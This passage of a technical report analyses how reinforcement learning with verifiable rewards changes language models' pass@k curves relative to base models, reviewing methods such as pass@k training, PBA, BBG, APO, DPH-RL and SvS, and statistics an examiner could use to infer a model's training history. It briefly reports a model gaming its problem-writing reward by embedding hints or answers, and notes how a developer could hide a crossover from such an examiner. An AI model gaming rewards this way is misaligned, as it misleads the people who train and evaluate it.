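| | Gemma-2-9B | MATH | 8 | 16 | – | 22.2 / 42.6 | 20.7 / 48.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 8 | 16 | – | 51.2 / 56.8 | 48.6 / 61.9 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | HumanEval (programming) | 8 | 16 | – | 37.7 / 61.0 | 35.8 / 71.9 |
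| | Gemma-2-9B | ARC-AGI-1, easy subset | 8 | 16 | – | 2.0 / 8.2 | 26.7 / 44.5 |
| Barakat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 500 MATH problems | 8 | 8 | 70.1 / 83.8 | – | 67.7 / 85.5 |

The "at least 17" is a deduction. Chen, Qin and colleagues write in their appendix that they drew eight samples per problem for everything except mazes. But pass@k can't be more than k times pass@1, and one base model in their mathematics results has a pass@1 of 0.2% and a pass@k of 4.3%. Even allowing for rounding, k must be at least 17.

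Pass@k training gives the higher pass@k in every row that includes both kinds of RLVR. For Gemma-2-9B on MATH, the margin is 5.8 points, with standard errors of about 0.7 on each score. This is good evidence that pass@k training beats ordinary RLVR, the only one of the three claims that Walder and Karkhanis's results can support. Chen, Qin and colleagues' results also support the claim that the trained model doesn't score below its base model at the tested k, at least on average, although they report no repeated runs. Barakat and colleagues' results support that claim at k = 8. None of these results shows that the trained and base models' curves never cross.

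The table is also weak evidence that pass@k training removes the crossover, because ordinary training hadn't produced one on these averages. In every row with a base model and an ordinary RLVR model, the ordinary RLVR model is also ahead of the base model at the largest k. The margin is only 0.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B, but ranges from 2.5 to 34.4 points for the others.

The most impressive gains come from tasks that the base model can barely do. On 9×9 mazes, ordinary RLVR left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 32.4% with one attempt and 33.0% with many. Pass@k training brought it to 94.6% and 100%. Chen, Qin and colleagues omit the untrained model from the maze results because the task is so difficult for it. A base model that solves almost nothing has almost no coverage to lose, so these gains are little evidence about whether pass@k training removes the crossover.

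Walder and Karkhanis also report a cumulative solve rate, the share of training problems that the model solved at least once during training. For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-AGI-1, it was 12% with ordinary RLVR and 84% with pass@8 training. The finished model may no longer solve some of these problems, so this rate doesn't measure that model's coverage.

### Where ordinary training had already crossed

The averages hide some crossovers. Chen, Qin and colleagues report separate results for 49 combinations of model and test (counting each puzzle category as a test). In ten of them, ordinary RLVR raised pass@1 above the base model's but lowered pass@k below it. These ten are the most useful part of their data, because they show what pass@k training does where there is a crossover to remove. The table gives each trained model's difference from the base model in percentage points:

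| Model | Test | Ordinary RLVR, pass@1 / pass@k | Pass@k training, pass@1 / pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | OlymMATH, easy | +2.1 / −10.4 | +2.0 / −5.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | OlymMATH, hard | +0.9 / −2.9 | +0.6 / −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | logic puzzles | +0.4 / −17.3 | +2.7 / −13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OlymMATH, easy | +0.6 / −3.4 | +0.7 / +1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OlymMATH, hard | +0.6 / −1.4 | +0.9 / +0.6 |
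| Llama-3.1-8B | logic puzzles | +7.6 / −3.7 | +8.9 / −2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | search puzzles | +6.1 / −2.3 | +6.2 / −2.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | +5.3 / −1.4 | +5.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-AGI-1 | +0.9 / −1.0 | +1.6 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KORBench (reasoning) | +1.2 / −0.3 | +11.2 / +17.6 |

After pass@k training, five of the ten crossovers are gone, and four of the remaining five are smaller than before. No clear crossover appeared in the other 39 combinations.

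Some of this improvement is probably chance. Selecting the cases where ordinary RLVR did badly also selects cases where it was unlucky, so a second training run would look better on those even if the method made no difference. Several of the differences are also tiny. The AIME gap of 1.4 points is less than half a problem on a 30-problem exam.

The two largest losses are harder to dismiss, and both remained after pass@k training. On logic puzzles, that training left Llama-3.2-3B 13.3 points below its base model at k = 8, even though its pass@8 across all the puzzles nearly doubled, from 7.3% to 14.1%. The objective averages over all the training problems, so large gains on some categories can outweigh losses on others. On grid puzzles, for example, the same model rose from 4.7% to 18.1%. A test of logic puzzles alone would therefore show a crossover that a test of the full set would miss.

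Pass@k training can also reverse the crossover. On MathVision, a set of 3,040 competition problems with images, it lowered Seed1.5-VL-Small's pass@1 from 54.6% to 53.9% and raised its pass@k from 72.5% to 75.6%. Barakat and colleagues found the same reversal, which the crossover test would miss.

### Does the crossover move to a larger k?

If pass@k training pushes the crossover to a larger k, a model trained on a small k should still do comparatively well when it gets many more attempts. Walder and Karkhanis provide a partial test because they trained separate models on different values of k. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B on MATH, in per cent:

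| Trained on | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 22.2 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| pass@2 | 21.5 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 45.3 |
| pass@4 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| pass@8 | 20.7 | 26.8 | 33.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| pass@16, older method | 19.5 | 25.4 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 44.8 |

The model trained on pass@2 leads the ordinary RLVR model by 3.3 points at k = 2 and by 2.8 points at k = 16, so the benefit extends beyond the k used in training. This fits the prediction, but without the base model's curve, we can't tell whether there was a crossover or whether it moved.

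The last row suggests that training on pass@k works better with more than k responses per problem. The older method requires k to equal the number of responses, here 16. Its model does worse even at pass@16 than the PKPO model trained on pass@8. Walder and Karkhanis suggest that the cause is a noisier gradient, since 16 responses contain only one set of 16 but 12,870 different sets of eight. A developer who wanted to protect pass@1024 by training on it would need well over a thousand responses per problem in each update.

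Small differences in these results deserve some caution. A second attempt always adds at least as much to pass@k as a third or fourth does. But after ordinary training, Llama-3.1-8B scores 67.38% on programming at k = 1, 67.45% at k = 2 and 69.22% at k = 4. The usual estimator couldn't produce those numbers from a single set of samples, but it could from separate samples for each k, given the size of the reported standard errors.

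*SimKO* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests much larger values of k, up to 256. Its method has a similar aim to pass@k training but doesn't reward sets of attempts. It finds the tokens where the model is most uncertain, which the paper calls forking tokens, and changes the update only there. In a correct response, it shares some of the credit among the K most probable candidate tokens at that step. In a wrong response, it penalizes the sampled token more heavily if it was the most probable candidate.

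For example, suppose the three most probable tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and the model samples the first one in a correct response. An ordinary update raises the first token's probability and lowers the other two. If SimKO shares 30% of the credit equally among the three, the update instead moves them towards 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which lowers the first token's probability and raises the others.

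Peng and colleagues report that SimKO achieves higher pass@k than GRPO across a wide range of k on mathematics and logic benchmarks, without a loss in pass@1. This supports the claim that SimKO beats ordinary RLVR, including at values of k where crossovers are common. A later version of the paper, *Beyond the Sampled Token*, also evaluates the pass@k training of Chen, Qin and colleagues at k = 256. Using this evaluation to test for a crossover would require comparing the trained model with its base model problem by problem, because average scores on small benchmarks can't distinguish a small loss from noise.

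### Does lost coverage come back?

A developer might also apply pass@k training to a model that has already lost coverage through ordinary (pass@1) RLVR. Chen, Qin and colleagues describe this order in their introduction, but their results tables mostly show pass@k training followed by pass@1 training.

The exception is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which went through two cycles of pass@k and ordinary training. Its average pass@k rose from 52.2% after the first cycle to 54.7% after the second. But ordinary RLVR hadn't lowered its average below the base model's 35.1%, so it had no overall deficit to recover from. The averages also don't show whether the model regained any locked problems.

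The model will probably recover poorly on those problems, because groups without a correct response still give no signal. If ordinary RLVR has lowered a problem's success probability to 0.0001, the chance of getting at least one correct response in 20 passes with groups of 32 is about 6%.

The order in the tables is probably closer to what developers would do, because finishing with ordinary training gives the best pass@1. However, the model then loses some of the coverage gained from pass@k training. Average pass@k in mathematics fell during the second stage for all four models, for example from 17.0% to 13.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the hard half of OlymMATH, that model went from 0.6 points above its base model after pass@k training to 0.8 points below, so the crossover returned. Walder and Karkhanis had a better result when they trained on pass@8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to pass@1.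 Their model matched ordinary RLVR at k = 1 and beat it at every larger k tested, but they again report no results for the base model.

A history of pass@k training therefore doesn't tell an examiner which curve to expect. The final stage of training matters too.

### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment has to start from a setting where ordinary RLVR does cross. Yang's controlled comparison is a good candidate, since all four GRPO models trailed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from around k = 200 and the SFT model never did. Adding pass@k training to that comparison would take the following steps:

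1. Train models from the same checkpoint with GRPO, with pass@8 training and with SFT, using the same problems. Give the two RLVR methods the same number of responses and updates. Repeat each run at least three times.
2. Run SFT twice over, once on the base model's own correct solutions and once on a stronger model's. This separates the effect of imitation from the effect of a better teacher.
3. Save checkpoints throughout, so that models can be compared at equal pass@1 as well as after equal training.
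4. Continue one finished GRPO model with pass@8 training and check whether its locked problems become solvable again.
5. Sample every model up to k = 4,096, in the same two rounds that Yang used.
6. Compare the pass@8 models with the base model and directly with the GRPO models, using a confidence band that covers the whole curve.

The direct comparison in the last step is easy to forget, but it is needed because GRPO can show a significant loss when pass@8 training doesn't, even if the two methods are equally bad. GRPO's result may fall just outside the error band and pass@8 training's just inside it.

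The main difficulty is testing enough problems. With 3,000 problems, Yang's GRPO model with groups of 8 trailed the base model by 0.57 percentage points at k = 4,096, with an uncertainty band of about ±0.67 points. With 8,000 problems, the band would shrink to about ±0.41 points, enough to detect a loss of that size more often than not. At the same sampling rates, this would take about 9.7 million responses per model. Stopping at k = 1,024 would reduce that to about 4 million and still cover the range of k where the GRPO models first fell behind.

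Showing that pass@k training removes the crossover is harder than showing that it doesn't, because a test that finds no loss could simply be too weak. The researchers would need to choose a margin in advance, say 0.2 points, and show that the whole band stays above −0.2 at every k up to the limit. If the pass@8 models fell behind at k = 1,000 instead of k = 200, pass@k training would not have removed the crossover, but finding it would take more samples. If SFT on the base model's own solutions also produced a crossover, the test would have a more basic problem than pass@k training, because a crossover would not be specific to reinforcement learning.

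### What a crossing would be worth

The earlier example assumed, hypothetically, that 50% of ordinary RLVR models and 5% of SFT models have a certified crossover. Suppose only 10% of pass@k-trained models do. If an examiner starts with even odds between pass@k training and SFT, finding a crossover raises the probability of pass@k training to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or about 67%. If the choice were between ordinary RLVR and SFT, the same finding would raise the probability of RLVR to about 91%.

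Finding no crossover would lower the probability of pass@k training only from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or about 49%. Since 90% of pass@k-trained models would show no crossover, the examiner would usually learn almost nothing from the test.

The examiner wouldn't know which kind of RLVR a developer might have used. If half of all RLVR models had pass@k training and half had ordinary training, 30% of them would show a crossover. Seeing a crossover would then raise the probability that a model had RLVR from 50% to 86%, and not seeing one would lower it to 42%. As more developers adopt pass@k training, both results become less informative.

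## Can other coverage-preserving methods remove the crossover?

Several methods besides pass@k training keep an RLVR model level with or ahead of its base model up to 256 attempts, and one has done so up to 1,024. This evidence is limited because many of the leads at large k amount to a few problems, few of the experiments include repeated runs, and some methods still left a crossover on certain models or tests.

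Two methods protect the model's ability to solve problems that the base model rarely solves. One keeps the model close to its base on those problems, and the other stops updates on problems it already solves. Others protect the tokens to which the base model assigns high probability, or the solutions it already gives reliably. Two more add new problems or continue training for much longer on varied tasks. Another group spreads probability over different correct solutions because, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the ordinary reward treats all correct solutions alike.

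### Holding risky problems close to the base model

Under GRPO, groups with no correct response leave boundary problems unprotected. Zhou's method, Per-Problem Base Anchoring (PBA), adds a pull back towards the base model on problems that the base model rarely solves:

1. Draw eight responses to each training problem from the frozen base model, and repeat this every 100 updates.
2. If at least one response is correct, train on the problem with GRPO as usual.
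3. If none is correct, ignore the rewards and penalise the model for moving away from its base on that problem.

The penalty is the average over tokens of log π(token) − log π₀(token), where π is the current model and π₀ is the base model. The third rule applied to about 70% of the training problems.

This penalty uses responses from the current model, so it can prevent the loss of a rare correct solution but can't restore one that has stopped appearing in those responses.

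Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH three times with GRPO and three times with PBA. These are the average scores on held-out Omni-MATH problems, in per cent:

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 22.4 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 36.8 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
| PBA | 29.0 | 42.9 | 58.0 | 67.9 | 73.0 |

At k = 256, GRPO scores 0.8 points below the base model and PBA scores 3.9 points above it. All three PBA runs beat the base model, with scores from 72.4 to 73.5. On MATH500, GRPO is still ahead of the base model at k = 256, so PBA has no crossover to remove there.

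Zhou also tried simpler changes to GRPO, with one run and one setting each:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1,000 updates | 25.0 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, stopped after 300 updates | 25.0 | 70.2 |
| KL penalty on every problem | 23.8 | 70.3 |
| Entropy bonus (a reward for spreading probability more widely) | 22.9 | 70.8 |
| PBA's penalty on a random 70% of problems | 22.4 | 69.7 |
| Leaving out the problems that PBA protects | 26.7 | 70.5 |
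| PBA | 28.8 | 73.2 |

All of these changes raised pass@256 above the base model's 69.1. Even stopping early did so, without reducing pass@1. But the simpler methods beat the base model by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, and GRPO's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7. Leaving out the hard problems produced a little under half of PBA's improvement over GRPO at both ends of the curve.

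On boundary problems, GRPO kept 19% of the base model's entropy (a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability) and PBA kept 71%. PBA's output is therefore still narrower than the base model's, even though its pass@k curve no longer crosses the base model's curve.

These results come from a single-author workshop paper that tests one model on two mathematics benchmarks. The entropy figures are from the 3,000-problem study, which inconsistently reports more lost problems among boundary problems than overall, for both GRPO (654 versus 201) and PBA (91 versus 73). Losing 654 of 3,000 problems would also lower coverage by 22 points, far more than the 0.8-point drop on the benchmark.

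The benchmark scores don't depend on these counts, but PBA's lead over GRPO at k = 1 is unusually consistent for separately trained models. It was 3.9, 3.9 and 3.7 points in the three pairs of runs, although each method's own score varied by about 1.5 points. Using the same random seed for both runs in a pair may explain some of this consistency.

### Stopping updates on problems already solved

Yuan and colleagues found that most RLVR updates go to problems whose pass@256 is already close to 1, so they proposed Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). BBG weights each problem's update by the estimated benefit to pass@16, averaged over the success rates compatible with the eight sampled responses. The weight is 6.00 for a problem with no correct responses, 2.09 with one, 0.66 with two and 0.19 with three. Problems with four or more correct responses get no update.

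These are pass@k weights with an allowance for uncertainty, so BBG resembles pass@k training. The two differ mainly when all eight responses are wrong. Such a group doesn't change the model in pass@k training, while BBG gives it the largest weight and makes all eight responses less likely. The probability this frees may go to a correct answer, although the update contains no information about which answer is correct. BBG also multiplies the reward for correct responses by 0.3, which slows the model's concentration on solutions it already finds.

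Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B once with each method. REINFORCE in this table is a simpler RLVR algorithm than GRPO, without the normalisation within groups (all scores in per cent):

| Test | pass@1, base / BBG | pass@256, base / REINFORCE / BBG |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 75.6 | 96.2 / 92.0 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 37.1 | 78.5 / 68.7 / 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 / 37.1 | 80.9 / 72.4 / 81.1 |
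| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 9.9 | 53.3 / 50.0 / 63.3 |

GRPO also fell below the base model at large k on all four tests, scoring 93.0% on MATH-500 and 46.7% on AIME at k = 256. BBG removed these crossovers within the tested range, but it led the base model by only two problems on MATH-500, less than one problem on Minerva, and three of the 30 problems on AIME (ten points).

On OlympiadBench, BBG's lead shrinks from 8.6 points at k = 1 to 2.7 at k = 16, 0.6 at k = 128 and zero at k = 256. The curves could plausibly cross just beyond 256 attempts.

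Early stopping was less effective here than in Zhou's experiment. Yuan and colleagues tested it on the version with reduced positive rewards but no gating. Stopping after 5 of 20 epochs raised pass@256 from 73.7% to 77.4% on OlympiadBench and from 77.9% to 79.4% on Minerva. Both scores were still below the base model's, so early stopping narrowed the gaps but did not remove the crossovers.

### Protecting likely tokens

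*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains lost coverage at the level of individual tokens. When training makes a wrong token less likely, other tokens gain the probability it loses, and those already likely gain the most. The logit of each of these other tokens (the score that the model converts into a probability) rises in proportion to the token's current probability. The logit of a token at 40% therefore rises 40 times as much as that of a token at 1%, even if the rarer token would have led to a correct solution.

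To see how much could be lost, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the beginnings of correct solutions to 1,000 MATH problems and checked its predictions for the next token. The correct token was the model's top prediction 84% of the time and among its top eight 97% of the time.

Their method, Anchored Policy Optimization (APO), changes the update only for wrong responses. For each token y in such a response, it takes the base model's eight most likely tokens at that position and removes y if it is among them. Call the remaining set S. Training then minimises

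λ · π(y)/π_old(y) − β · π(S)/π₀(S),

where π is the current model, π_old the version that generated the response, π₀ the base model, and π(S) the total probability of the tokens in S. The settings are λ = 1.05 and β = 0.1. The first term lowers the probability of y, and the second raises the combined probability of the alternatives. A KL penalty would also push the model to divide its probability among the alternatives as the base model does, while APO leaves that division free.

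This freedom also limits the protection, because a single token can supply nearly all of π(S). The pull on each token in S is again proportional to its current probability, so an alternative whose probability is near zero gets almost no pull.

Wang and colleagues drew 256 samples per problem on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Averaging the three tests gives these pass@256 scores, in per cent:

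| Model | Base | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 65.8 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 76.7 | 74.7 | 72.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50.6 | 36.4 | 40.6 | 40.6 |

APO exactly matches the base model on each of the three tests for both Qwen models. It is slightly ahead in the averages that Wang and colleagues report, but those averages also include MATH500 and Minerva, which have only 16 attempts per problem. On Llama, APO is ten points below the base model at k = 256 despite a higher average pass@1, so the crossover remains.

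An ordinary KL penalty preserved as much coverage as APO on two of the three models. At k = 1, however, APO's average over all five tests was 3.5 to 6.1 points higher. A developer who cares about performance at both small and large k would prefer APO, but the KL penalty would have been enough for someone who only wanted to hide a crossover on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Penalising what the model stops producing

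The usual KL penalty, called reverse KL, averages log(π/π₀) over the trained model's own responses. Its weakness is that a solution drops out of the average once the trained model stops giving it. Forward KL averages log(π₀/π) over the base model's responses, so solutions that the base model would give stay in the average even if the trained model no longer gives them.

Suppose the base model gives one of two solutions with probability 0.1, and training lowers this to one in a million. The reverse KL is 0.105 and the forward KL is 1.06. If the probability then falls to zero, the reverse KL hardly changes, while the forward KL becomes infinite. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the concentration of probability to the use of reverse KL for similar reasons, and argues that a forward KL penalty could in principle avoid it.

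*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a method called DPH-RL. Before training, DPH-RL samples eight responses to each problem from the base model. Problems that the base model solves reliably, at least six times out of eight for Llama, go into a protected set. On those problems, the trained model gets no reward, only a penalty for losing the base model's stored correct solutions. It trains on all other problems with no penalty. PBA instead protects the problems with no successes.

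With forward KL, the gradient of this penalty on a stored solution is the SFT gradient. DPH-RL therefore partly imitates the base model's own correct solutions, which makes it harder for an examiner to choose between "RLVR" and "SFT". A second version uses Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each model with the average of the two.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries in SQL. Bird is the test set for the training task, and Spider contains queries from other domains. Greedy accuracy is the score for one attempt in which the model always picks its most likely token (all scores in per cent):

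| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@8 | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 69.8 | 71.8 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 84.1 |
| DPH-RL, JS, penalty on all problems | 57.4 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 90.3 |

Both main versions of DPH-RL beat the base model at k = 8 on Bird but fall below it at k = 16, so they move the crossover to a larger k without removing it. A version that applies both the reward and the penalty to every problem stays ahead of the base model at k = 16, but its greedy accuracy is 1.1 points lower than GRPO's. This version still crosses over on Spider, where its greedy accuracy is 0.8 points above the base model's and its pass@16 is 2.9 points below.

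In mathematics, the outcome again depended on the model. Across seven tests with 8 to 64 attempts per problem, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 55.1% before training, 51.8% after GRPO and 54.2% after DPH-RL with JS. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages were 65.4%, 67.7% and 70.7%. GRPO's average was already above the base model's for Qwen, so the Qwen result is evidence that DPH-RL increased coverage, but not that it removed a crossover.

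The JS penalty is also bounded, because JS divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) uses this bound to prove that a JS penalty of fixed strength can't always stop a model from concentrating on one strategy. If the best strategy's reward exceeds every other strategy's by at least Δ and the penalty has weight β, the best strategy's share at the optimum is at least 1 − β log 2/Δ. With β = 0.05 and Δ = 0.5, that share is at least 93%.

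### Writing new training problems

*Beyond Pass@1* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes the training problems instead of restricting updates. Its method, SvS, finds problems that the model solves only occasionally, gives the model one of its own correct solutions, and has it write a new problem with the same answer. The model then tries to solve the new problem, and the checker can grade its attempt against the original answer.

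At first, the model could earn the problem-writing reward by putting hints or even the answer in the problem. Liang and colleagues therefore reward a new problem only if the model solves it at a moderate rate.

They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems and averaged its scores on six competition tests:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.2% | 35.2% |
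| Ordinary RLVR | 22.5% | 44.6% |
| Ordinary RLVR, continued for longer | 24.6% | 46.3% |
| Ordinary RLVR, extra responses to hard problems | 21.7% | 50.9% |
| SvS | 27.9% | 53.1% |

The fourth row supports the idea that small rollout groups cause part of the loss. Extra responses to hard problems raised pass@32 by 6.3 points without adding any new problems, although pass@1 fell slightly. SvS did better on both measures, and longer training explains little of its advantage. Luck may have favoured some models in the comparison, because Liang and colleagues chose checkpoints by their AIME scores and two of the six tests are AIME.

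Ordinary RLVR's curve didn't cross the starting model's on these averages either. The more relevant result comes from MATH-500, where the curves extend to k = 1,024. Ordinary RLVR fell behind the starting model at large k, while SvS stayed ahead. Among these methods, this is the only test beyond 256 attempts in which ordinary RLVR crossed and the alternative didn't. MATH-500 is easy for a model of this size, so the difference at k = 1,024 is probably only a few problems.

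### Training for longer on varied tasks

Most of these results suggest that longer training reduces coverage, but ProRL argues that it can expand what a model can solve, based on running reinforcement learning for much longer than usual on varied tasks. Liu summarises ProRL's position as a claim that prolonged training keeps the trained model ahead of its base.

But ProRL-1.5B is one of the two models with certified crossovers in Yang's 32k-token test, so prolonged training didn't remove the crossover there. Prolonged training may still have expanded coverage on other kinds of tasks, because the test contained only competition mathematics.

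### Does removing the crossover cost the whole pass@1 gain?

PBA's scores seem to contradict Liu's claim that removing the crossover eliminates the entire gain in pass@1. PBA scored 18.8 points higher than the base model at k = 1 and 3.9 points higher at k = 256. Liu concludes that PBA's loss against the base model is "only deferred past the measured budget". That may be true, since a crossover could still occur above k = 256, but nobody has measured one.

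If PBA's curve never crosses the base model's, at least one of Liu's assumptions must fail. The proof that a crossover must occur assumes fine coverage (the hardest problems depend only on below-average strategies) and training that reweights strategies only by their average success. PBA doesn't fit the second assumption well, because it treats some problems differently from others and ignores the reward on those it protects.

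An example shows that dropping the second assumption is enough. Suppose ten problems each depend on one of three strategies, and the right strategy solves a problem half the time:

| Strategy | Problems | Weight before / after training | Success rate before / after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.15 / 0.30 |
| B | 3 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.30 / 0.15 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.05 / 0.05 |

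Pass@1 rises from 0.185 to 0.230. The base model solves three problems at a rate of 0.30 and six at 0.15, while the trained model solves six at 0.30 and three at 0.15, so the trained model leads at every k. Each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, and the hardest problem depends on the weakest strategy, so both exclusive specialization and fine coverage hold. Ordinary RLVR in Liu's model would also take weight from C and eventually cause a crossover. A method that protects C's problem can avoid the crossover and still raise pass@1.

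In the example, B's three problems still become harder, as Liu's main theorem requires. Exclusive specialization must fail only if pass@1 rises and no problem becomes harder, and none of these experiments shows both. Zhou reports lost problems even with PBA, although the counts are unreliable.

Liu's model also holds each strategy's success rate on each problem fixed. Real training might improve a strategy itself, for example by reducing arithmetic mistakes. This would make every problem that depends on the strategy easier without taking probability from another strategy. New training problems might work partly this way.

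Sampling Zhou's base and PBA models up to k = 4,096 would help separate these explanations. A crossover soon after k = 256 would support Liu's reading. If PBA stayed ahead, the success counts for each problem would show whether it had no losses or had them only on easier problems.

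## Which statistics of solved problems and final answers would still differ?

Final answers are the most promising evidence once the pass@k curves stop crossing. In Yang's controlled comparison, GRPO reduced the number of different final answers per problem from 18.2 to about 4, and SFT reduced it to 8.6. Statistics based on success rates are less useful because they change after both kinds of training or depend heavily on how the examiner samples. Measurements by Chen, Qin and colleagues suggest that pass@k training keeps wrong answers more varied than ordinary RLVR does, which would make a pass@k-trained model look more like an SFT model.

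### Equal curves can come from different problems

Suppose a base model and a trained model have these success rates on three problems:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Trained model | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |

Both models have the success rates 0.6, 0.1 and 0, so their pass@k is the same at every k and D(k) is always zero. With 128 attempts, each model almost certainly solves two problems, but the trained model solves C instead of B.

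Yang gives the general formula:

D(k) = k ∫ (1 − u)^(k−1) · [F_base(u) − F_trained(u)] du,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and F(u) is the share of problems that a model solves with probability u or less. The formula contains no information about which problem has which success rate, so a pass@k comparison can't detect an exchange like the one between B and C.

The same is true of Zhou's measure of coverage change, the trained model's pass@256 minus the base model's. Zhou treats a positive value as an expansion of coverage, but a model that gained 40 problems and lost 30 would also have a positive value.

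### Cover@τ

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose a different summary in *Beyond Pass@k*, called Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. An examiner can estimate it as the share of problems with an observed success rate of at least τ.

In the two-problem example, training raises the success rate on one problem from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers it on the other from 0.02 to 0.0001. Cover@0.5 rises from 0% to 50%, reflecting the gain in reliability, while Cover@0.01 falls from 100% to 50%, reflecting the loss of a rare success.

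Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) at each τ. At k = 1, every τ has the same weight. At k = 256, half the weight is on values of τ below 0.27%, so pass@256 depends mostly on how many problems the model has any real chance of solving. A model with higher Cover@τ at every τ also has higher pass@k at every k, but the reverse doesn't follow.

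Cover@τ makes reliability easier to see, but it has the same limitation as pass@k. The two models in the three-problem example have identical Cover@τ curves.

Cover@τ is the fraction of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. Pass@k training should raise it at low τ, but raise it less than GRPO does at high τ. This is an inference from the update weights, which almost vanish on problems that the model already solves. A short SFT run could also leave few problems with success rates near 1, so this pattern wouldn't show that a model had undergone pass@k training.

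### Lost and gained problems

To find exchanges between problems, an examiner can draw n responses to each problem from both models and count the lost (locked) problems and the gained ones, which only the trained model solves. Yang reports the lost problems for the four RLVR models in the 32k-token test, and the numbers of gained problems follow from the published differences:

| Model | Lost | Gained | Net change, out of 1,060 problems |
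|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 33 | 12 | −21 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 33 | 11 | −22 |
| AceReason-7B | 14 | 22 | +8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 22 | 21 | −1 |

Skywork-OR1 was level with its base model at k = 128, but the two solved different sets of problems. This could be a real exchange that the pass@k curve misses, or it could be chance. If both models solve a problem with probability p, the chance of a false loss is

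(1 − p)^n · [1 − (1 − p)^n],

which can be as high as 25%. The chance of a false gain is the same, so two batches of responses from one unchanged model would also show losses and gains that roughly balance.

For DeepScaleR, Yang's counts allow a rough estimate of how many problems would appear lost by chance alone. Its base model solved 27 problems once in 128 attempts, 22 twice, and 46 three to eight times. If these were its true success rates, an unchanged model would appear to lose about 14 problems, compared with DeepScaleR's 33. The clearest losses are among the 26 problems that the base model solved five to eight times. DeepScaleR never solved five of them, although an unchanged model would have at most a 0.6% chance of missing a given one.

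An examiner could measure the false losses directly by drawing a second batch from the base model and comparing it with the first. A second batch from the trained model would show which of its losses persist.

It is less clear whether lost problems separate RLVR from SFT, because Yang's tables of locked problems cover only RLVR models. In the controlled comparison, Yang describes seven problems that the base and SFT models solved but all four GRPO models failed in 256 attempts. One requires a probability bound guaranteed by Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and variance. The base model gave the correct bound once and most often gave the answer for a normal distribution. The SFT model gave the correct bound 39 times. The GRPO models never did, and gave the normal-distribution answer more than 80% of the time.

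These seven problems illustrate a difference, but to measure how common it is, the examiner would also have to count problems that the GRPO models solved and the SFT model didn't. Clear losses were rare. Of the 49 problems that the base model solved five to eight times in 256 attempts, the GRPO model with groups of 4 lost three, and the one with groups of 16 lost one.

Pass@k training would probably prevent the clearest losses first, though this is again an inference. At p = 0.04, or about five successes in 128 attempts, 73% of rollout groups of 32 contain at least one success, so training can correct a fall in p. At p = 0.002, only 6% do. Most of the remaining losses would be on problems that the base model solves once or twice in 128 attempts, where a real loss is hardest to distinguish from chance.

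### Spread at equal base success

RLVR can also send two equally difficult problems in opposite directions, as ProRL's results on two AIME problems showed. The spread is the typical standard deviation of the trained success rates among problems with the same base success rate. Yang estimates it as follows:

1. Fit a curve that predicts a problem's trained success rate from its base success rate.
2. Split each model's responses to each problem into two halves. In each half, subtract the predicted trained success rate from the observed one.
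3. Multiply the two differences for each problem, then average the products over all problems.
4. Subtract the average that fitting errors alone would produce, and take the square root.

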